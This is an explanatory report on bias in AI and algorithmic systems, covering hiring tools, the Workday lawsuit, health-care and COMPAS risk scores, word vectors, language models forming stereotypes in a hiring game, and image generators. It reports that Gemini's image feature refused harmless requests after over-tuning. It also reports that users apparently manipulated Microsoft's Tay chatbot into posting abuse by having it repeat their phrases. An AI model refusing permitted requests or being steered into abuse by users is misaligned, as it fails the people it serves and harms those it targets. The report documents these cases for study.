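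Unlike in ordinary hiring, a single vendor's judgement can affect several of a person's applications. The vendor keeps each person's game results and reuses them for up to 330 days, and some employers share a model. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In the experiment with fictitious applications, repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected by chance.

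*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment. Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, an earlier document for applicants, says that an outside firm audits the tool for bias every year, as New York City law requires. These audits offer limited reassurance because the city's guidance appears to tell auditors to pool data across positions and employers.

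Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, told HR Dive, a trade publication, that she had expected the company's tools to follow best practice. She advised employers to let a random selection of applicants past the first stage and see how they do. This would show how some of the people a model would have rejected turn out, which a record of past decisions does not include.

### Mobley v. Workday

American courts have not yet decided whether a company that sells hiring software is liable when the software discriminates. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them, and that some rejections came within hours. The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces,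 which Workday disputes. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026) reports their argument that Mobley's degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race.

Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, which leaves the claims about unequal effects. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she also ruled that Workday could plausibly be an "agent" of the employers that use its tools, so the plaintiffs can sue Workday itself.

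The race claim is brought under Title VII, the disability claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the age claim under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 have. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that the age law does not let job applicants sue over unequal effects, according to HR Dive. The disability claim relies partly on proxies such as gaps in employment and medical leave. Lin dismissed an additional race claim about Asian American applicants in June because the plaintiffs had not raised it properly, but Mobley's own race claim continues.

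In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request in November and asked her to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that its customers make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. If Workday is right, this weakens the case that the AI caused the rejections, but Lin has not ruled on the claim. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

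No court has found that Workday's software is biased. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a claim can survive without being proven. Certifying a class would settle only whether applicants can sue together.

Workday calls the claims false. A spokesperson told the business news site CXM (2026) that the company's technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if that is true, the technology could still rely on proxies for those traits. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. But the plaintiffs will not see its bias-testing data, because the court ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects the data (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

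## Aiming at the wrong target: health care, criminal risk scores and learning by trial and error

Labels in hiring software often record somebody's judgement of a person. Other labels record plain facts, such as how much a patient's care cost or whether the police arrested someone again. Such a fact can still be a poor proxy for what matters, and a worse one for some groups than for others.

### A program that predicted cost instead of illness

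Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex health problems. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. Outsiders can rarely inspect this software, but Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues obtained one widely used program's inputs and scores, along with the patients' later medical records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) reports their results. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students.

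The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Each year the program used a patient's insurance claims from the year before, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to calculate a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3% for extra help. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

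The program's label was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and the program was fair when judged against that label. Among patients with a median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995.

But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

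Black patients in the study were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, so their care cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540. Comparing only average spending would have hidden the problem, because the higher figure could suggest that a program that predicts cost would favour Black patients.

Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain why less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that some Black patients distrust doctors or get worse treatment from them. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

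To estimate how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the gap in health, but it is not a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance. The simulation also never brought in sick white patients whom the software had scored too low.

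A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share who were Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
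| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected also accounted for less of the total spending, so an insurer that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would still choose the cost model. The developer's choice was understandable, since hospitals run these schemes partly to save money and most of the industry predicted cost too. However, the schemes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on some other kinds of care.

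The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted illness at each score.

The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The developer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and that difference fell by 84%, to 7,758. They did not need to give the model any information about race or change how it learned.

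The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so even the better label could understate the needs of people with poor access to care.

### COMPAS and two ways to count mistakes

Criminal courts also use risk scores, but there a high score can keep someone in jail instead of getting them help. The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), which scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial.

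For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked whether the police arrested each person again within two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
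| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again. Of the 1,795 Black defendants who were not, COMPAS had rated 805 (45%) as higher risk. This false-positive rate was 23% for white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had given a low score to 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants (the false-negative rate). ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

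Equivant said in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company grouped defendants by the score they received. Among those rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A rating therefore meant roughly the same thing for both groups, and if anything it slightly understated the risk for Black defendants. Statisticians call a score calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

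*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also affected the percentages that COMPAS's developer relies on in its argument. But it had little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains.

By the company's own standard, COMPAS did worse on gender. About 61% of men rated high risk (a score of 8 or more) reoffended within two years, compared with about 48% of women with that rating. A judge who read the scores the same way for everyone would have overestimated the danger women posed. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. Removing gender from a system can therefore make it less fair if the same answers predict different outcomes for men and women.

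### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that a score generally cannot meet both standards when one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending. An example with two groups of 100 people shows why.

Suppose the police will rearrest 60 people in group A and 40 in group B. A tool flags 60% of these people in each group, which is 36 in A and 24 in B. If two thirds of the flags in each group are correct, the tool must flag 54 people in A, 18 of them wrongly, and 36 people in B, 12 of them wrongly.

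Only people who will not be arrested can be wrongly flagged, and there are 40 of them in A and 60 in B. The tool wrongly flags 18 of the 40 in A, a false-positive rate of 45%, and 12 of the 60 in B, a rate of 20%. It treats the groups alike in the company's sense, but a person in A who will not be arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in B.

There are two obvious ways to repair this, and each breaks something else:

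- The tool could wrongly flag more people in B, 27 instead of 12, which raises the false-positive rate there to 45%. It would then flag 51 people in B and be right about only 24 of them, so a flag would be 47% reliable in B and 67% reliable in A.
- The tool could wrongly flag fewer people in A, 8 instead of 18, which lowers the rate there to 20%. For flags to stay two-thirds reliable, it could correctly flag only 16 people. It would then miss 73% of future reoffenders in A but only 40% in B.

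The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let r be the share of a group that reoffends, c the share of those reoffenders whom the tool flags, and p the share of flags that are correct. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × r × c. For every correct flag there are (1 − p)/p wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the N × (1 − r) people who do not reoffend gives

false-positive rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − p)/p × c.

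If c and p are the same in both groups but r is not, the false-positive rates must differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly (so p is 1) or flags no reoffenders at all. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores with many levels, which holds unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof does not imply that the gap must be as large as the one in Broward County. In the example, if flags were correct 90% of the time instead of two thirds of the time, the false-positive rates would be 10% and about 4%. A more accurate tool would therefore help both groups and narrow the difference without removing it.

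Until then, someone has to choose between equal false-positive rates and a score that means the same thing for everybody. A judge has good reason to want the consistent score, but a defendant who would not reoffend also has good reason to care about the risk of being wrongly flagged. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a different cut-off for each race, but it would then treat two people with the same predicted risk differently because of their race.

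### Arrest is not the same as crime

Both sides in the dispute measured reoffending by arrests. ProPublica did so because Northpointe had, and because there is no record of who actually committed a crime. But arrests depend partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

Suppose 40 of 100 people in each group commit a new crime, and the police arrest 30 of them in group A and 20 in group B. A tool that predicts arrests accurately will give group A higher scores, even though both groups offend equally often. The error rates don't reveal this, because they count the 10 undetected offenders in A and the 20 in B as people who did not reoffend. In a 2018 paper, also in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, Joshua Loftus and colleagues make the general point that a score can satisfy either standard and still preserve a bias in the recorded outcomes.

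In ProPublica's uncorrected data, police rearrested 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants. The data cannot show how much of this difference comes from policing and how much from offending. The hospital researchers could check spending against blood tests, but court records contain no comparable evidence of undetected crime.

### Job advertisements that cost more to show to women

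An objective can also produce unequal results when the data contain neither prejudiced decisions nor a misleading label. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), for example, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied an online advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries and was open to both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it.

Women who saw the advertisement were, if anything, more likely than men to click on it, so the system was not responding to a lack of interest. Lambrecht and Tucker traced the gap to price. Advertisers bid in automatic auctions to show an ad to a particular person, and many pay extra to reach young women.

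Suppose the job advertiser bids 5 cents for each view, whoever the viewer is, and the other advertisers bid less than that for 60 of every 100 men but only 50 of every 100 women. The job advertisement then reaches 60 men for every 50 women, although nobody wanted to exclude women. The advertiser could bid more for women, but it would get fewer views for its money, so software set to maximize views per dollar will not do that unless someone changes the objective.

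### Stereotypes about groups that do not exist

Language models can develop a bias from their own experience, even about people whom nobody has written about. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. They told each model that it was a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belonged to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.

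The game lasts 40 rounds. In each round, the player sees a job opening, such as doctor, lawyer, childcare aide or janitor, and chooses among four applicants, one from each group. The player immediately learns whether that person was a good fit, and earns a point if they were. The player does not know that every applicant has the same 90% chance of success in every job.

Suppose a player's first choice for doctor is a Tufa applicant. The hire has a 90% chance of succeeding, and if it does, a player who wants points has a reason to pick a Tufa again for the next medical job. If a Weki applicant happens to fail as a lawyer, the player may not try another, and so never gather the evidence that would correct the mistake.

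The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes, according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them, and measured how far each group ended up in particular classes. Their stratification index is

2 − the average, over the four groups, of −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of a group's hires that fall in class i. A group whose hires are spread evenly over the four classes contributes 0, one split evenly between two classes contributes 1, and one confined to a single class contributes 2.

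Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires rarely spread out perfectly evenly. Human players scored 0.84, and afterwards rated some of the invented groups as more competent or caring than others. The most advanced models averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 1.83. Only Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B came close to the human score, with 0.89 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Within each family, newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results do not show whether that trend has continued.

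The models do not seem to have started with associations between the made-up names and certain jobs. A group that a model favoured for medical jobs in one run often got other jobs in another, and the models showed little sign of a fixed pattern when the researchers gave them only a single vacancy. This evidence is weaker for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 when it answered without written reasoning. Its choices were more alike from run to run, so it may have had some initial leaning.

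With equal applicants, every way of hiring earns about 36 points on average, so a model loses no points on average by giving all the medical jobs to the Tufa. The objective rewarded only successful hires and did not discourage segregation.

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect:

- **More reasoning or randomness.** Asking models to write out their reasoning usually made little difference. A setting that makes answers more random significantly lowered the score of only one of the four models tested, and that model still scored above the human players.
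- **More failures.** When the researchers cut the chance of success to 10%, models tried more of the groups. But when they gave GPT-4o more realistic success rates, which varied by job, its score was 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it, still well above random hiring.
- **More information.** In a similar game about where to settle refugees, telling models each person's age and education reduced the index by 0.70 on average. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42, so relevant details helped more than arbitrary ones.
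- **Appeals to fairness.** Asking the model to be fair, or describing the city as one that valued diversity, sometimes helped but had a much smaller effect than changing the reward.
- **A bonus for variety.** The researchers added 1/(1 + n) points for each hire, where n was the number of people from the same group whom the player had already hired in that class of job. Almost every model except Google's Gemini then separated the groups less than random hiring would.

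The bonus worked because it made variety part of the objective, but it is hard to apply outside a game. If some groups really are better suited to certain jobs, perhaps because they had more access to training, the bonus leads to fewer successful hires, and an employer may not know beforehand whether they are. An employer that rewarded its software for choosing people by race could also break discrimination law.

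The game also makes learning unusually easy, whereas an employer may wait months to find out how a new hire is doing. More than 90% of companies use AI somewhere in recruitment, according to a survey cited in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), but a model that starts afresh with each applicant cannot build up a stereotype in this way. The risk is greater for AI agents that remember their earlier choices and keep making new ones with little supervision.

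## Stereotypes absorbed from text and pictures: language models and image generators

The groups in the hiring game had no history, so the models could form stereotypes about them only during play, but people have been writing about real groups for centuries. A base model learns by predicting the next word, and a stereotype can make its predictions more accurate. Suppose that in the training text, the words "The nurse said that" come before "she" 80 times and before "he" 20 times. Training pushes the model towards giving "she" a probability of 80%, because that fits the text best. This happens even if no sentence in the text says that nurses are women. It also happens whether the writers knew that the nurse was a woman or only assumed so.

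### Word vectors

Such associations are hard to locate in a large language model, which stores what it has learned across billions of numbers. Researchers first measured them in a simpler technology called word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Software works out the numbers from the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the words are. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

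Word vectors also support a kind of arithmetic. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so software can work out that man is to king as woman is to queen. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) tried this on a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News articles. They reported in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that the method that produced "queen" also matched "woman" with "homemaker" when "man" was paired with "computer programmer".

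To test whether the bias went beyond a single analogy, the researchers had software generate 150 pairs of words that differ in roughly the way "she" and "he" do. Ten American crowd-workers, people paid online for small tasks, judged each pair. For 29 pairs, including "nurse" and "surgeon", at least five of the ten said the pair reflected a stereotype. The researchers also ranked occupations by how far their vectors leaned towards "she" or "he". This ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A second set of vectors, trained by another method on web pages, ranked the occupations in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81), so the pattern was not limited to news writing.

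Counting phrases would have missed some of these stereotypes. "Male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to mention what they find unusual. The word vectors still put "nurse" closer to "woman", since they reflect all the contexts in which the word appears.

Gender also affected the similarity between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues calculated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to "softball". Deleting the words "she" and "he" would leave that link in place, as with the netball club on a résumé.

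The researchers proposed a repair that finds the direction that best separates pairs such as "she" and "he", then removes the component along that direction from words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and keeps it in words such as "grandmother". Somebody has to decide which words belong in each group. A stricter version made every neutral word equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather", which erased a useful difference, because English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one.

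### Comparing word vectors with people

Psychologists measure people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly they pair one idea with another. People who associate flowers with pleasant things, for example, pair the two faster than they pair insects with pleasant things. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced an equivalent test for word vectors that uses the cosines between vectors instead of reaction times.

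The test needs two sets of reference words, such as A = {he, man} and B = {she, woman}. The score of any other word w is

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over the words a in A − average of cos(w, b) over the words b in B.

Suppose "engineer" has a cosine of 0.40 with "he", 0.36 with "man", 0.22 with "she" and 0.18 with "woman". Its score is the male average minus the female average, 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18, so it leans male. Suppose "mechanic" scores 0.12, "nurse" −0.20 and "librarian" −0.10. "Engineer" and "mechanic" average 0.15, and "nurse" and "librarian" average −0.15, a gap of 0.30. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.156, gives an effect size of 1.9. The largest possible value is 2, which occurs when scores are identical within each group but differ between the groups.

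Caliskan and colleagues used vectors trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web. They found every human association that they looked for, including these:

| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant ones | 1.17 | 1.41 |
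| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, the arts with female ones | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, the arts with female ones | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The human tests and the word vectors show bias in the same direction, but the researchers warn that the effect sizes are not comparable. The subjects of the human tests were people and the "subjects" here are words, so the third row does not show that the vectors are more sexist than the public.

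Some of the associations were also accurate. Across 50 occupations, how strongly a job's name leaned towards female words had a correlation of 0.90 with women's share of the American workers in that job in 2015. An accurate association can still harm an individual. In an example from Bolukbasi and colleagues, a search for computer science students finds two pages that are identical except for the names John and Mary, and a search engine that used these vectors could rank John's page higher.

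The association between African American names and unpleasant words has no factual basis. Caliskan and colleagues found it again with names from an earlier experiment, in which employers offered 50% more interviews to applicants with white-sounding names than to applicants with the same résumés and Black-sounding names. The finding shows that ordinary text contains enough information for a machine to learn this prejudice, though it does not prove that employers picked up theirs from reading.

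Modern language models calculate a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the surrounding text, so a test of fixed vectors does not measure these models directly. But the models learn from the same sort of writing, and they pick up associations with dialects as well as with names and jobs.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay acquired its offensive language differently. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, and within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft executive Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitted a critical oversight, according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*. Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that it repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary.

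A small group of hostile users may have corrupted the chatbot Tay after its release, which would be an example of what Friedman and Nissenbaum call emergent bias. A company can prevent this by not letting a chatbot learn from its users. That precaution doesn't remove associations learned in pretraining, which are in the model before anyone uses it and come from millions of writers, most of whom meant no harm.

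### How a caption steers a picture

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, mostly taken from the web. To train a generator such as Stable Diffusion, developers add random noise to a picture, and a neural network learns to use the caption to help predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. At each step it usually makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them. This keeps the picture close to the prompt but reduces variety. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) multiplied the difference by 7.5, and they note that changing this setting can substantially alter who appears in the pictures.

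The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender or skin colour, but a realistic picture has to show both. The generator fills them in from what it learned about pictures with similar captions.

### The audits of 2023

Researchers test image generators for stereotypes by requesting many pictures of people in a job, without mentioning gender or race, and counting who appears. In early audits, Federico Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 10 prompts, and Sasha Luccioni and colleagues generated 30 for each of 146 prompts, according to a table in Mucher, Pham and colleagues' *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026).

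Gupta and Brown report that Bianchi's team found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew workers according to historical stereotypes instead of the present workforce. They also report that Luccioni's team found that men and white people dominated across a wide range of occupations. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, adds that explicitly asking for a picture that went against the stereotype had only a limited effect in Bianchi's tests.

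The best-known count is Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023). Reporters generated 5,100 pictures with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words connected with crime, and judged each person's gender by eye. Women appeared in 7% of the pictures of doctors and 3% of the pictures of judges, although they make up 39% of American doctors and 34% of judges, according to the summary *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*. Women's share of the pictures exceeded their share of the workforce in only four jobs, all low-paid: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker.

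Race followed a similar pattern. About 70% of the fast-food workers in the pictures had darker skin, whereas 70% of American fast-food workers are white, according to a thread by the reporters reprinted in the AI Incident Database. Bloomberg reported that more than 80% of the pictures for "inmate" showed people with darker skin, although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population. These comparisons are rougher than those for gender because skin tone in a picture is not the same as race in official statistics, but the gaps are too wide for that difference to explain them fully.

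### Gender in newer generators

The newest generators differ much more from one another, but most still show too many men in pictures of people at work. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial systems with 75 prompts, and software made by Contreras's own company, Aymara, judged the pictures.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
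|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

The figures fit a general tilt towards men better than they fit Contreras's conclusion that the systems amplify stereotypes about jobs. The first row does show amplification, but in the last row amplification would have meant fewer than 17% men, and the pictures showed more. The share of men ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3, with 52% for Google's Imagen 4 and 67% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1. A share near 50% does not prove that a generator is fair, since it could reach that share by making every engineer a man and every nurse a woman.

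Other audits also find large differences between products. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish labour statistics to compare two generators. In jobs with roughly equal numbers of men and women, Ideogram showed women in 48% of its pictures and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 3%. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney showed men in 73.9% of 134 pictures covering 67 occupations. The share was 82% when the prompt named the job and 66% when it described the work, so wording can change the result substantially.

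New versions of a generator are not always fairer than old ones. Gupta and Brown made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, the share of women was lower than in the US workforce by 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in the later SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed more women in several traditionally female jobs, but 98% of its pilots were men, up from 80–88% in earlier versions.

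The size of these gaps is uncertain because Gupta and Brown used software called DeepFace to classify gender. It labelled 71–80% of the social workers in the three older versions as men. Bloomberg's reporters, who sorted their pictures by hand, had found more women among Stable Diffusion's social workers than in the real workforce. Different prompts or settings could explain the discrepancy, but DeepFace may also have mistaken women for men, as the products in *Gender Shades* did. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is reassuring about the overall gender skew but is weak evidence about any one job.

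### Race in newer generators

Prompts that don't mention race still produce mostly pictures of white people. Balestri asked two commercial generators for "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", using each prompt 400 times per generator. DeepFace classified 96% of the people in the pictures from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as white, and 97% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. None of Google's 1,600 pictures showed a Black person.

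Google's generator produced images of women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's produced images of men 71% of the time. OpenAI's result depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with men appearing 99% of the time for "a human being" but 27.5% of the time for "someone". Image generators therefore no longer always default to men, at least when the prompt does not mention a job.

Mucher and colleagues examined race in more detail with prompts that named a job, a place or a surname. They ran 150 prompts 100 times each on three fast, cheap image generators and compared the results with the US census. All three showed too few Black people. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 pictures that a classifier labelled Black, and its share was too low for every prompt where the true Black share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall, partly because it showed many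 Asian people, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones.

Using the census as a benchmark is debatable, since these products have users all over the world. Mucher and colleagues do not claim that matching it would be fair. They note that 5% of American lawyers are Black, and leave schools and other buyers to decide whether pictures of lawyers should reflect that figure or a more equal future.

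Image generators can also draw people differently by race, even when the prompt specifies who should appear. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, with prompts that named a nationality or race but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with three programs that estimate attractiveness. Faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people ranked in the bottom three on all three measures.

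The scoring programs could be biased, so the researchers also ran them on photographs of real people. On the main measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in photographs and 0.61 above them in generated pictures. Bias in the scoring cannot easily explain why the gap was larger in generated pictures. The researchers did not identify the cause. It could be the training pictures or later tuning towards pictures that users like, which can involve using reward models to score pictures.

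### Does a generator exaggerate its data?

Bloomberg wrote that Stable Diffusion amplified stereotypes, meaning that its pictures were more skewed than American society. Researchers often use "bias amplification" more narrowly, for output that is more skewed than the training data, which a comparison with labour statistics cannot establish. If 97% of the judges in the training pictures were men, a generator that drew 97% of judges as men would only be matching its data. Pictures on the web may well be that unrepresentative. Balestri cites research showing that image searches for jobs such as doctor and engineer return far more men than women.

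In an early study from 2017, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues measured amplification, in the narrower sense, in software that labels what is in a photograph and who is doing what. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) summarises their finding that common training collections contained gender bias and that models trained on them showed more of it. To see how this can happen, suppose women appear in 67 of every 100 training photographs of cooking. When new photographs are too unclear to show who is cooking, a model makes the fewest mistakes by always answering "woman", so women make up 100% of its answers for those photographs.

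This explanation does not carry over directly to image generators, because they don't have to give one best answer. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with LAION, the captioned web pictures it was trained on. The generator at first seemed to exaggerate the link between gender and occupation considerably, but LAION's captions often mention gender, while the researchers' prompts did not.

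Suppose the training data contain pictures of 70 male and 30 female engineers. The captions for 20 of the women include the word "female", because writers tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse". The other 80 captions just say "engineer", and 10 of those pictures, or 12.5%, show women. A generator that shows women 12.5% of the time when a user types "engineer" accurately reproduces their share of the pictures whose captions resemble the prompt, even though women are 30% of the engineers in the data.

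When Seshadri and colleagues accounted for such differences, the measured amplification fell drastically. This is good evidence that much of the apparent amplification comes from a mismatch between captions and prompts. Users still get the more skewed pictures, though, because they rarely specify a gender.

### Gemini's correction

Developers can try to correct a generator's defaults after training. Google did this with an image feature it added to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. But users who asked for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024).

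On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse to make pictures of any particular group.

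A developer can get more varied pictures by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to a prompt before it reaches the generator. Raghavan did not say whether Gemini did this. Either way, Google faced the same problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues had with word vectors, where a correction for "nurse" should not apply to "grandmother". A rule that treats the prompts "a football player" and "a German soldier in 1943" alike will get one of them wrong, because the first leaves ethnicity open and the second mostly settles it.

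Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. Its generators now make them again, but Balestri's results from January 2026 suggest that a plain request for "a person" no longer triggers much correction for race. Balestri used Google's developer interface, so the Gemini app may behave differently.

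## How a rater's preference becomes a model's behaviour

Google gave few details of how it had tuned Gemini's pictures, but *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains in detail how OpenAI used RLHF to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The mathematics of the method shows what can happen to a rater's preference, prejudiced or not, at each stage.

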